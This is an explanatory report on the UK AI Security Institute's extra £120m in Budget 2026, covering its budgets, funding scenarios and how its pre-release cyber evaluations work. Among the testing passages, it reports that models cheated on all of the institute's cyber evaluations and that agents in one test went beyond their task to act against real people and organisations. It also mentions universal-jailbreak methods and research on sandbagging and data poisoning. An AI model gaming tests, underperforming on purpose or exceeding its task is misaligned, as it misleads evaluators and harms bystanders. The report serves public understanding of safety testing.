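# The £120m of extra funding for the UK AI Security Institute in Budget 2026

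## The institute and the October 2026 announcement

The AI Security Institute (AISI, or "the institute") is a British government research body. Its staff test the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them, and study how these models might go wrong or help people do harm. On 24 October 2026 the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, announced an extra £120m for the institute. John Healey, who runs the Treasury as Chancellor of the Exchequer, included the sum in his Budget four days later.

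The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. In June the government picked the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair, and by September the group had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government made it a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth stayed on as chair and Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, became the first director. Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, took over as interim director in 2025.

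In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its brief. It would concentrate on dangers such as cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and would not work on bias or free speech.

The institute has never been a regulator, a role the government ruled out when it founded the institute. It has no legal power to demand a model from a company or to stop a release. Companies hand over their models by agreement, and the institute gives them and ministers test results, research papers and advice.

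It is hard to say which department now houses the institute and therefore pays for it. According to *Spending Review*, a June 2025 article in Civil Service World, it was a directorate (an internal division) of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers have since reorganised the departments. By October 2026 there was a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the culture department had "Digital" back in its title.

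Official publications from October 2026 suggest that the institute's most likely home is the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. The Cabinet Office was the lead publisher of the 12 October press release on AI risks, and the institute was one of three co-publishers. On the same day, the Cabinet Office and the new business and science department jointly published the AI minister's speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). But leading a press release doesn't show that a department holds the institute's budget, and the Treasury named no department in its passage on the £120m.

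### How the money gets there

Every few years the UK Treasury holds a spending review, which sets how much each department may spend in each of the next several years. Roughly once a year the Chancellor presents a Budget to the House of Commons, with tax changes, new economic forecasts and adjustments to spending. A Budget can add to what a department received in the last review. The £120m is "additional" because it comes on top of money that the 2025 review had already promised.

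The institute is funded from the science department's budget and has no spending review settlement of its own. In 2025 the Treasury agreed a total with the department. Civil Service World reported that this included £2bn for carrying out the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, of which £240m was for the institute. Because the institute's money is part of a department's budget, it has to be transferred when ministers reorganise departments.

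Each department has two spending limits, and a single announcement can draw on both. The resource limit (RDEL) covers running costs such as salaries and bought-in services, and the capital limit (CDEL) covers lasting assets such as buildings and computers. After the 2025 review, the science department explained its spending plans in a memorandum published by UK Parliament, which listed extra money for the satellite company Eutelsat as £141.0m of capital and £15.2m of resource. For a research body, the split is hard to guess from outside because the Treasury's accounting rules also treat much research and development as capital.

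The distinction also matters for the government's fiscal rules. Under these rules, which Healey set out in his *Budget 2026 speech* (2026), tax receipts must cover day-to-day spending, and government debt must be falling as a share of the economy. Salaries for the institute's researchers count against the first rule, but a computing cluster does not. The rules hardly constrain spending of this size. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) gives the margin against the first rule as £15bn in 2029-30. Even if the whole £120m were running costs in that one year, it would use less than 1% of the margin.

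Spending announced by a Chancellor still needs Parliament's authority, which it gives by voting on the Estimates, the yearly requests in which each department asks for money under set headings. The institute's £120m should eventually appear there against a named department, with a year and a split between resource and capital.

The £120m comes at a slightly awkward time, partway through one spending settlement and within about a year of the talks over the next. The 2025 review set running-cost budgets up to March 2029 and capital budgets for a year beyond that. Healey has promised another review in 2027, which will set the budgets that follow.

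### From 12 to 28 October

Ministers' first step that month, on 12 October, concerned law and preparation more than money. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they said they were acting because AI was becoming more capable and more widely used. They promised to extend two pilot projects in which frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, had helped to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems. They would also look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, against AI risks. They counted loss of control among those risks, meaning that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct it. They would also consider how to identify and report near misses,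 as well as incidents that did damage.

The institute was involved in two of the measures. Its scientists were evaluating the latest models, following work with leading developers and the US government. They were also looking at how to respond to incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. They did this with the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's cyber defence agency. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident involving agents could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are built to handle.

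Two developments in the week before the Treasury's announcement strengthened the argument. Flaws known as PHP2Shell forced government websites across Europe offline, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, also told the BBC that officials had used AI tools to find 500 previously unknown flaws in UK public sector systems.

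The Treasury published its plans on Saturday 24 October. Chancellors commonly release the more welcome parts of a Budget a few days early. Healey gave the package a wider theme than security, and *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) led with jobs. Days after Barclays revealed plans to cut 5,000 posts in an efficiency drive involving AI, Healey spoke of a "distinctively British approach" that would protect workers. The institute's £120m was the second item under the heading of AI security.

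Healey delivered the Budget on Wednesday 28 October. It included the £120m unchanged, along with a new National Agentic Security Unit with £40m to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls. In *Budget 2026*, a report from the day for the newspaper City AM, Koopman (2026) quoted Healey telling MPs that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI".

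The unit's £40m is separate from the institute's funding, though its work is close to what the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre had taken on two weeks earlier. The unit will develop ways to monitor rogue agents and respond to incidents, while the institute mainly assesses beforehand what a model can do.

### What the Treasury promised the institute

In one sentence of HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government announced "an additional £120 million investment in the AI Security Institute". The aim was for the UK to remain "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks". To do this, the institute is to carry out testing and research, build a shared scientific understanding of new AI systems, and develop technical standards for reducing the risks it finds.

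That sentence includes no dates, so the size of the annual increase is unclear. If the institute receives the money in a single year, its budget for that year rises by £120m. If the money runs from April 2027 to March 2029, when the running-cost budgets from the 2025 review end, it comes to £60m a year. Over four years, it would be £30m a year. The government was more specific about other funding in the same package. The AI Economics Institute, which studies the effects of AI on productivity and jobs, gets £23m "over three years", and research on how AI will reshape employment gets £10m "per year".

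The Treasury also did not divide the sum between running costs and capital. The word "investment" does not settle the matter, because ministers use it for almost any kind of spending. The split has a large effect on what the institute can do. Running costs cover salaries, and the institute needs reliable funding every year because it competes with AI companies for staff. Capital would do more to fund computing equipment. If most of the money is capital, the institute could have too few researchers to use the equipment it buys. If most of it is for salaries, it is unclear who would pay them once the money runs out.

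### The package around the £120m

The Treasury listed four items with sums attached under AI security. The institute's share of them is 29%.

| Item | Sum | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for a new AI Biosecurity Lab; £65m for tracking biological threats and developing medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
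| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | AI tools that look for cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25m challenge fund for UK companies |
| Total | £415m | |

The remaining money backs British industry and research. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists it in full. The Sovereign AI Fund, through which the state invests in UK AI companies, gets £60m, and a scheme for research and procurement gets another £60m. Local partnerships receive £30m, the AI Economics Institute £23m, a chip design academy £18m and an AI challenge prize £15m. These six items total £206m, and adding the security money brings the package to £621m. EconoTimes noted that the government did not present that figure as a total.

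The sum excludes two further promises. One is the £10m a year for research on jobs, which has no end date and so no obvious total. The other is a Centre of Excellence in Manchester, where the National Cyber Security Centre will train government cyber and AI specialists. Press accounts of the package do not give the cost of the Manchester centre.

The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed up to £200m between them to the biosecurity lab, which is why the government could advertise it as worth up to £300m. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100m in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models through its Rosalind Biodefense programme. Anthropic will provide up to £100m in model credits, access and technical support. A credit is a prepaid right to use a company's own product.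 Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the £200m is credits and model access "rather than cash".

None of it goes to the institute. This separation is useful because the institute tests models from both companies. The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation that uses AI to spot biological threats early and speed up vaccines and treatments. Ministers say they modelled the lab's freedom to recruit and move quickly partly on the institute's.

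The total rose on Budget day. Besides the £40m for the agentic unit, Healey committed £24m to cyber security in public services such as hospitals, schools and local authorities. The increase accounts for most of the difference between press headlines. Reports from before the Budget, including those by Koopman and Stan, put the package at "more than £600m", which fits the £621m, while Koopman wrote of "more than £700m" on 28 October.

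The itemised sums add up to slightly less than the headline figure. Adding £40m and £24m to £621m gives £685m. Counting three years of the £10m for jobs research would bring the total to £715m, which may explain the headline figure, but this is a guess.

Both totals include money for purposes other than countering AI threats. Of the £621m in the first announcement, £415m was for security, or about two thirds, so describing the whole £600m as money against AI threats overstates the security part by about half. The Budget-day additions were both for security and raised its share slightly, to £479m out of £685m, or 70%.

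Even the £479m includes a good deal of spending that is not about the behaviour of AI systems. The vulnerability centre and the cyber shield will use AI to defend computer networks against all kinds of attackers, and much of the biosecurity money would be useful in an ordinary disease outbreak. Only the institute's £120m and the agentic unit's £40m pay for examining or containing AI systems themselves. Together they make up £160m, a little under a quarter of the £685m.

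## How the £120m compares with the institute's earlier budgets

Before the Budget, the institute was due to receive £60m a year until March 2030, which comes to £240m over four years. If all of the £120m is new and arrives within that period, the total rises by half, to £360m. The increase looks smaller against 2025-26, because the institute's annual budget had fallen from £69m to £60m in April 2026. (The government's financial year runs from April to March, so 2025-26 ended in March 2026.)

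Ministers can announce a sum without saying when they will pay it. A department then allocates an amount for each year, which it may revise until late in that year, and its accounts later record what the body it funds spent. Announcements of funding for the institute go back to 2023, and allocations go back to 2025-26. The department's budget papers give no usable figure for what the institute spent in any year.

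### The taskforce's £100m and the missing years

When ministers made the taskforce permanent in November 2023, they put its initial funding at £100m. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), promised that the institute would get the taskforce's 2024-25 funding again each year for the rest of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed that much. The paper gave no cash figure for 2024-25, so readers could not tell how much money had been promised.

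The taskforce's £100m is hard to compare with the annual budgets that followed, because ministers did not say how many years it covered and the taskforce had a wider job than the institute. Besides testing models, the taskforce looked for uses of AI in the public sector and worked on strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities. The department kept those two tasks when the institute began, and some of the £100m presumably paid for them. Comparing the £100m with a later annual budget of £66m would suggest a steep cut that may never have happened.

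DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, the memorandum that explains the department's revised budget to Parliament, records no research spending by the institute in 2024-25. It gives the reason that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26", although the institute had existed for about 17 months by then.

The most likely explanation is that the institute got its own line in the department's research tables in April 2025, and its earlier costs are recorded under another heading. They may be among the "other DSIT programmes", which came to about £624m in 2024-25. Officials counted the institute's 2024-25 spending as zero, so the 100% rise their table shows for the next year is not meaningful.

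DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66m in *Research and development (R&D) allocations for 2025/2026*, published in April 2025, and called this "continued investment". If ministers were keeping the 2023 promise at that point, the institute's 2024-25 budget was also about £66m. This is an inference from one phrase and a conditional promise, and confirming it would require the department's detailed accounts.

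### The annual budgets since April 2025

By the time of the Supplementary Estimate, DSIT had raised the institute's 2025-26 budget from £66m to £69m. The department explained only changes of more than 10%, and this one was 4.5%, so the reason for the increase is unknown.

The June 2025 spending review gave the institute £240m over four years. *Research and Development (R&D) plans to 2029/2030* (DSIT, 2025), published that October, allocated it £60m a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30, 9% less than the original 2025-26 allocation of £66m. Civil Service World had reported the £240m without saying which years it covered. The same article described the department's digital funding as lasting three years, so a reader could have assumed the same period for the institute and mistaken the cut for a rise to £80m a year.

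According to a footnote to the plan, the money was for "planned activity to maintain current operations", so the government had not budgeted for the institute to grow before 2030. The institute was the only body in the plan with the same cash figure in all four years. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, was to rise from £220m to £400m over the period, and funding for the National Measurement System from £131m to £145m. DSIT expected its overall research budget to grow faster than inflation. The institute's £240m was about 0.4% of that budget.

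The lower figure took effect in April 2026. In its *Main Estimate memorandum 2026 to 2027*, published that May, DSIT (2026) put the institute's budget for the year at £60m, which was £9m (13%) below the revised budget for 2025-26. The department said only that the fall was "in line with the Spending Review settlement". It's hard to see how the institute could maintain its current operations on 13% less money. Perhaps the 2025-26 budget included one-off costs, but the department did not mention any.

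| Period | Amount | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2023 | £100m | Announced for the taskforce, with no years attached |
| 2024-25 | Unknown | No separate line in the department's research tables |
| 2025-26 | £66m, later £69m | Allocated |
| 2026-27 | £60m | Allocated |
| 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £60m a year | Planned |
| Years not stated | £120m | Announced in October 2026 |

An undated page on the AI Security Institute's website still lists "£66m in funding per financial year". That matches the original allocation for 2025-26 but is £6m too high for 2026-27. Using it as the baseline for the £120m would slightly understate the increase.

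### Actual spending, and computing in kind

All the annual figures in the table are budgets, and a department's actual spending can differ widely from its budget. The National Audit Office (2025) found in its *DSIT overview 2024-25* that DSIT spent £735.5m less than its estimate that year. This doesn't mean that the institute underspent. Large gaps often arise because a few big payments fall in a different year than planned. For example, a £95m payment for the Met Office's supercomputer was delayed from 2024-25 to 2025-26.

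DSIT said the yearly figures in its October 2025 plan were a guide and might not match final spending, because it wanted to be able to move money between years and programmes. In May 2026 it added that its research table was context and not a firm commitment. The £60m for 2026-27 could therefore have risen or fallen since May without any announcement.

Some of the institute's resources do not appear in its budget. In 2023 ministers promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of state-funded supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. The institute says it has priority access to more than £1.5bn of computing, including the government's programme for an even larger class of supercomputer. The £1.5bn is the value of the whole programme, and other researchers use the machines too. The institute's share of the use is not public, but if it used 5% of the capacity,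 that would be worth £75m, more than a year of its cash budget.

The money for these machines appears elsewhere in the government's accounts. In 2025-26 DSIT counted the AI Research Resource within the budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. For 2026-27 DSIT listed the expansion of the AI Research Resource as one of the main reasons for a £150.3m rise in a different unit's budget. UKRI also had £240m for large-scale computing in 2026-27 alone, the same amount as the institute's entire four-year settlement.

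The £120m raises the institute's cash by half, but raises its total resources by less, because those also include computing power. Budget comparisons across the years leave out changes in that computing power. The 2025 spending review cut the institute's cash but also paid for a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, so the institute may have gained computing power while it lost money for staff and contracts.

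### What the £120m adds in each year

Neither HM Treasury's announcement nor press reports of the Budget give dates for the funding, though the Treasury's detailed costings may. Until a yearly breakdown is published, outsiders can only work through the possibilities. The amounts below are in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation, and assume that the £60m a year stays in place.

| How the £120m arrives | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 |
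| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra money | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Evenly over four years | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Evenly over the last three years | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rising over the last three years | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Evenly over 2027-28 and 2028-29 | 60 | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| All in 2027-28 | 60 | 180 | 60 | 60 |

The £120m seems unlikely to be spread evenly over four years, though that is the simplest assumption, because Healey delivered the Budget seven months into 2026-27. To spend an extra £30m before the end of March, the institute would have to raise its spending almost immediately from about £5m a month to about £11m. It could do that by buying equipment or paying for large contracts in advance, but not by hiring.

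An April 2027 start is more plausible. Spread evenly over three years, the extra funding would then bring the institute's total to £100m a year, two thirds more than its existing budget and 45% more than the £69m it had in 2025-26.

A rising profile would suit a research body better, since recruitment takes time. It would also give the institute £120m in 2029-30, twice its planned budget, and so a much higher starting point for later years. In the two-year case, by contrast, the institute's budget would double in April 2027 and halve again in April 2029.

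The money could also run past March 2030, since the forecasts in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* go up to 2031-32. This is less likely, because the Treasury has yet to set departments' budgets for the years after March 2030. Spread over the five years from April 2027, the £120m would come to £24m a year. Only £72m would fall inside the current spending review period, and the increase on the £240m would be 30% instead of 50%.

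The institute's existing settlement includes a figure for 2029-30, a year for which the 2025 review set only capital budgets, so the £60m a year is probably mostly capital. If the £120m is also mostly capital, it too could run to March 2030, which would favour the three-year cases over the two-year one.

It would also mean that "capital" is a poor guide to what the institute buys. Research spending classed as capital can include researchers' pay. Until 2026-27, DSIT counted even the cost of the UK Space Agency's corporate staff as capital. A Treasury document that labelled the whole £120m as capital would therefore not show that the institute would spend it all on machines.

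### What inflation does to the increase

A budget that stays at £60m buys less each year as prices rise. The table below converts each cash figure (in millions of pounds) into 2025-26 prices. Inflation up to 2030 is unknown, so the conversion assumes 2% a year, the Bank of England's target.

| | 2025-26 | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing plan, cash | 69 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
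| Existing plan, 2025-26 prices | 69 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 55.4 |
| With £120m over the last three years, cash | 69 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| With £120m over the last three years, 2025-26 prices | 69 | 58.8 | 96.1 | 94.2 | 92.4 |

With the new money, the institute would have about a third more purchasing power in 2029-30 than in 2025-26, rather than about a fifth less. That is a substantial gain, though well short of the two-thirds increase found by comparing £100m with £60m in cash.

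About a third of the £120m is needed to keep the institute's budget at its 2025-26 level after inflation. Maintaining that level, £69m a year, would cost about £220m over the three years from April 2027. The existing plan provides £180m, so about £40m of the new money fills the gap and the other £80m pays for growth.

If inflation were 3% a year rather than 2%, closing the gap would take £46m, and the £100m budget for 2029-30 would be worth £88.8m in 2025-26 prices. Conflict in the Middle East had pushed up costs for households and businesses by the time of the Budget, so the 2% assumption may be too low.

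### Whether the money is additional

In its announcement, HM Treasury called the £120m "additional", which could mean that the institute's budget rises by the full amount or that the money adds to total public spending on this kind of work. It would not add to total spending if the government had taken it from another research or security programme. There is fairly good evidence that the institute's budget rises by the full amount, but little evidence either way about total spending.

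The £120m is unlikely to be part of the existing £240m settlement announced again, even though it equals exactly two years of the institute's existing £60m annual funding. The Treasury used "additional" for the money going to the institute and the Sovereign AI Fund, both of which already had funding from the 2025 review, and "new" for bodies it was setting up, such as the vulnerability centre. If the £120m were part of the £240m, "additional" would be false, and the department's published yearly figures would make that easy to show.

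The sum also does not seem to repeat an earlier top-up. DSIT said in its May 2026 memorandum that the Treasury had given the department no additional funding since the 2025 settlement, so any increase for the institute must have come in the five months between the memorandum and the October announcement.

It is harder to tell where the £120m came from. HM Treasury said that all policy in the Budget was "fully funded over the forecast", but that covers the Budget as a whole and does not identify the source of any one item. The department's recent papers show several ways in which a programme can receive more money without any increase in total spending:

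- A department can move money between its own programmes. The plan of October 2025 itemised £55.4bn of a £58.5bn research budget, because DSIT was still settling the details of some programmes. The remaining £3.1bn could have covered the £120m many times over, though much of it probably had a purpose already.
- Another part of government can pay. In 2026-27 the department's extra funding for a youth technology scheme and for cyber resilience came from security budgets elsewhere in government.
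- A department can carry unspent money into a later year, as DSIT did with £180m for EU research programmes. The later budget goes up, but only because the earlier one went down.

None of these would make the money less useful to the institute, but they would matter to anyone who uses the £120m to measure how much more the government is spending on AI risks.

The £120m may appear in DSIT's accounts as a slightly smaller sum, as happened with new Treasury money in 2025. In the Spring Statement that March, the then Chancellor gave DSIT £42m to test uses of AI in public services. DSIT's memorandum for 2025-26 listed this as £40.5m, on its own line in a table of changes since the spending review. The Treasury had adjusted the announced sum under the Barnett formula, which it uses to work out the shares of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The same proportion would reduce £120m to about £116m,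 but the deduction may not apply to the institute, since national security is a matter for the UK government alone.

The equivalent papers for 2026-27 should show whether the £120m is new in this sense, but a change of department will complicate them. Computer Weekly reported that the minister Ruth Anderson has said the institute will be part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while UKRI goes to the new business and science department. This fits the Cabinet Office's leading role in the October announcements. It also means the institute's existing £60m a year has to move between departments.

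When DSIT took over some cyber security teams from the Cabinet Office in June 2025, their budget moved in that year's Supplementary Estimate. If the same happens now, the institute's old and new money could reach its new department at the same time. An increase of £100m in that department's budget for the institute might then consist of £60m that DSIT used to hold and £40m from the Budget. Any spare DSIT research money given to the institute would also have to move between departments, so it should appear as a transfer rather than as new Treasury funding.

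## What the money is to pay for

The Treasury wants the £120m to pay for testing, research and work on technical standards, all of which the institute already does. The Treasury did not mention a new programme, a number of models to test or a deadline for a standard, so the institute's current work is the best guide to what the money might buy.

Testing and research are hard to tell apart at the AI Security Institute. A test measures a particular model's ability, but working out how to measure that ability is research. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's dated list of publications, includes two studies from 26 October 2026 that could count as either. In one, staff checked whether filtering the training data of protein models works as a safeguard. In the other, they tested whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from a published paper.

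### How a pre-release evaluation works

Before institute staff can evaluate a model ahead of its release, they have to agree with the company which version they will get, when, and whether the company will switch off the safeguards for them. The institute signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began working with Microsoft in May 2026, and it has older arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Almost the only expense in arranging access is senior staff time. This stage can also fail, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that it did for 17 days in autumn 2026.

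Staff then decide which risks to look for. On its website the AI Security Institute gives seven examples of research areas:

- cyber misuse, meaning how much a model can help with attacks
- safeguards, and how well they prevent misuse
- alignment, or how reliably a model behaves as its makers intend
- control, which means overseeing a model that may not be fully aligned
- autonomy, including whether a model could copy itself or evade people's attempts to control it
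- influence over people's views
- society's resilience as AI spreads

Staff may have only days to test a model after it arrives, so they need to build the tests for all of these beforehand.

The AI Security Institute has described its cyber tests in the most detail. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes a set of 96 narrow tasks, each of which checks a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software. The institute grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. The easiest suit a technical person who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require more than ten years in the field. For comparisons with older models, the institute uses a subset of 70 tasks, only eight of which are at the expert level, so there are few tasks that can distinguish the strongest models from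 one another.

A cyber range is a broader test of whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without help. The institute used to adapt public hacking puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and showed little about how defenders' monitoring would affect an attack. The institute therefore moved to custom ranges, which need outside specialists as well as its own engineers. It thanks the security firm SpecterOps, on the firm's *Cyber Ranges for AI* page, for designing and building the ranges used in its earlier research.

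The tests use computing, which the institute measures in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model's performance varies between attempts, so staff give it five tries at each narrow task and typically ten runs on a range. In the July study, they capped each range run at 100 million tokens. A run of that length cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The institute has found that models solve harder tasks when they can use more computing, so the cap affects the result.

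Staff need separate runs to test a model's abilities and its safeguards. They turn the safeguards off to learn what the model could do for someone who got around them, and leave them on to try to get around them. In February 2026 they published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. Models that anyone can download are easier to test because their safeguards tend to be weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the cyber tasks, staff asked again a few times.

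They also have to read what the model did, because scores can be misleading. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has built software to search the records of long runs, but a person who understands the task still has to decide whether a success was genuine.

A raw success rate means little until staff compare it with something, such as human performance. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. This requires experts, who are expensive. Comparing a new model with older ones is cheaper, provided the old tests are still hard enough. In the July study, the best downloadable model performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, which gives defenders a rough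 idea of how long they have before similar abilities spread.

The company gets findings it can act on before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these evaluations with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. Narayan, quoted in Computer Weekly, described the aim as fixing weaknesses before the models are "widely used". The institute also briefs ministers, officials and allied governments, and publishes some results, model by model or in summaries such as the trends report. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists transparency, public understanding and better-informed debate as the government's reasons for publishing. Briefing and publishing take staff time but almost no computing.

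### GPT-6.2 Astra on the Zero Energy range

The institute's test of two OpenAI models in late 2026 shows how these stages fit together. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the hardest range the institute had built. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps helped to build it and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

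The designers of earlier ranges planted a weak path for a model to find. Zero Energy had no planted path, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies. The institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team said in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the aim was to see whether a model could find and exploit a route on its own. A success on Zero Energy therefore meant that the model had found something the range's designers had missed.

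The team ran a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched the model. The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table also includes results on two earlier ranges, taken from a May 2026 news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
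| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company network) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
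| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's judgement that both models had reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

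Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model more access at the start than the designers had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns against concluding from this result that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

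It is hard to judge how much the setup error helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error alone did not make the range easy, because that model failed every time. The lack of defenders may matter more. A competent security team would have a long time to notice something during a 15-hour run, and the result doesn't show whether the model would have gone undetected. It is still strong evidence that the newer models can get through a well-designed network that nobody is watching, which is relevant to the government's claim that risks are rising.

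### Cheap to run, expensive to build

At the median prices, the 23 successful runs on Zero Energy cost about $6,700 in total. The institute's existing budget of £60m a year is about £6,800 for every hour of the year, so the model usage cost less than one hour's funding.

The five months of building cost far more, though the institute has not published a figure. If five people worked on the range full time, at £100,000 a year each including overheads, their labour would have cost about £210,000, roughly 40 times the cost of the successful runs. The number of people is a guess, but even one person's time would have cost several times as much as the model usage.

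The institute also has to keep paying for new tests, because models learn to solve the old ones. The Last Ones, a test range, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by the institute's estimate. No model had completed it before April 2026. By May one model was solving it in most of its attempts, and the institute was soon working on harder ranges. Zero Energy, another range, was then solved the first time the institute tried the new models on it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

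Once a model solves a range every time, the range can only set a minimum for its ability. Time and cost still give some information, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 40% of what GPT-6 Astra spent. But if the next model also succeeds in every run, its success rate will not show whether it is slightly or vastly better, so the institute needs a harder range.

A harder range may also cost more to run. The obvious next addition is a team that defends the network during the attack, and human defenders would have to work through runs that can last more than a day. AI agents could defend the network for less, but staff would then have to show that the agents were a fair substitute for people.

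A smaller project in 2026 had a similar balance of costs. For two weeks, the institute's engineers used frontier models to look for security mistakes in a copy of their own research platform. The AI Security Institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* puts the model usage for the whole project at under £1,000. Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up but needed the most human time, because the model wrongly reported many problems as serious and only experienced engineers could tell which ones were.

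Making tests safe also costs money, and probably more than it used to. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone outside their task and acted against real people and organisations. Staff had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests while several teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, tightened controls on internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how they design evaluations. Most testing was able to resume at the end of September, though there was still more work to do, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

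The more capable models become, the more the institute will have to spend on containing them during tests. This work produces no test results, so it is easy to leave out when estimating what an evaluation costs. Some of the £120m could go on containment without the institute testing more models than before.

### Research and the Alignment Project

The institute's research goes well beyond testing new models. Its staff have run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science* in December 2025. They worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to study how attackers could corrupt a model by planting bad data in its training material. They have also compared ten ways to detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. This work supports the testing, because pre-release evaluations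 may understate what models can do if sandbagging goes undetected.

The institute also funds outside research. In 2024 it invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 each to study how society can cope with AI's risks. It announced 20 awards the following April, worth at most £4m in total.

The Alignment Project is much larger. Alignment research is about how to build AI systems that do what people intend, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from February 2026, argues for funding it now because methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones. According to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, grant holders also get mentoring from the institute's scientists and access to computing.

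By March 2026 the project had up to £27m to distribute. Individual awards can reach £1m, and if the first 60 projects share the whole sum, the average is £450,000. Some of the £27m is private money, so the full sum can't be counted as spending from the institute's budget. Narayan (2026) called the project a "funding consortium" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament. The government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution at £5.6m, about a fifth of the total.

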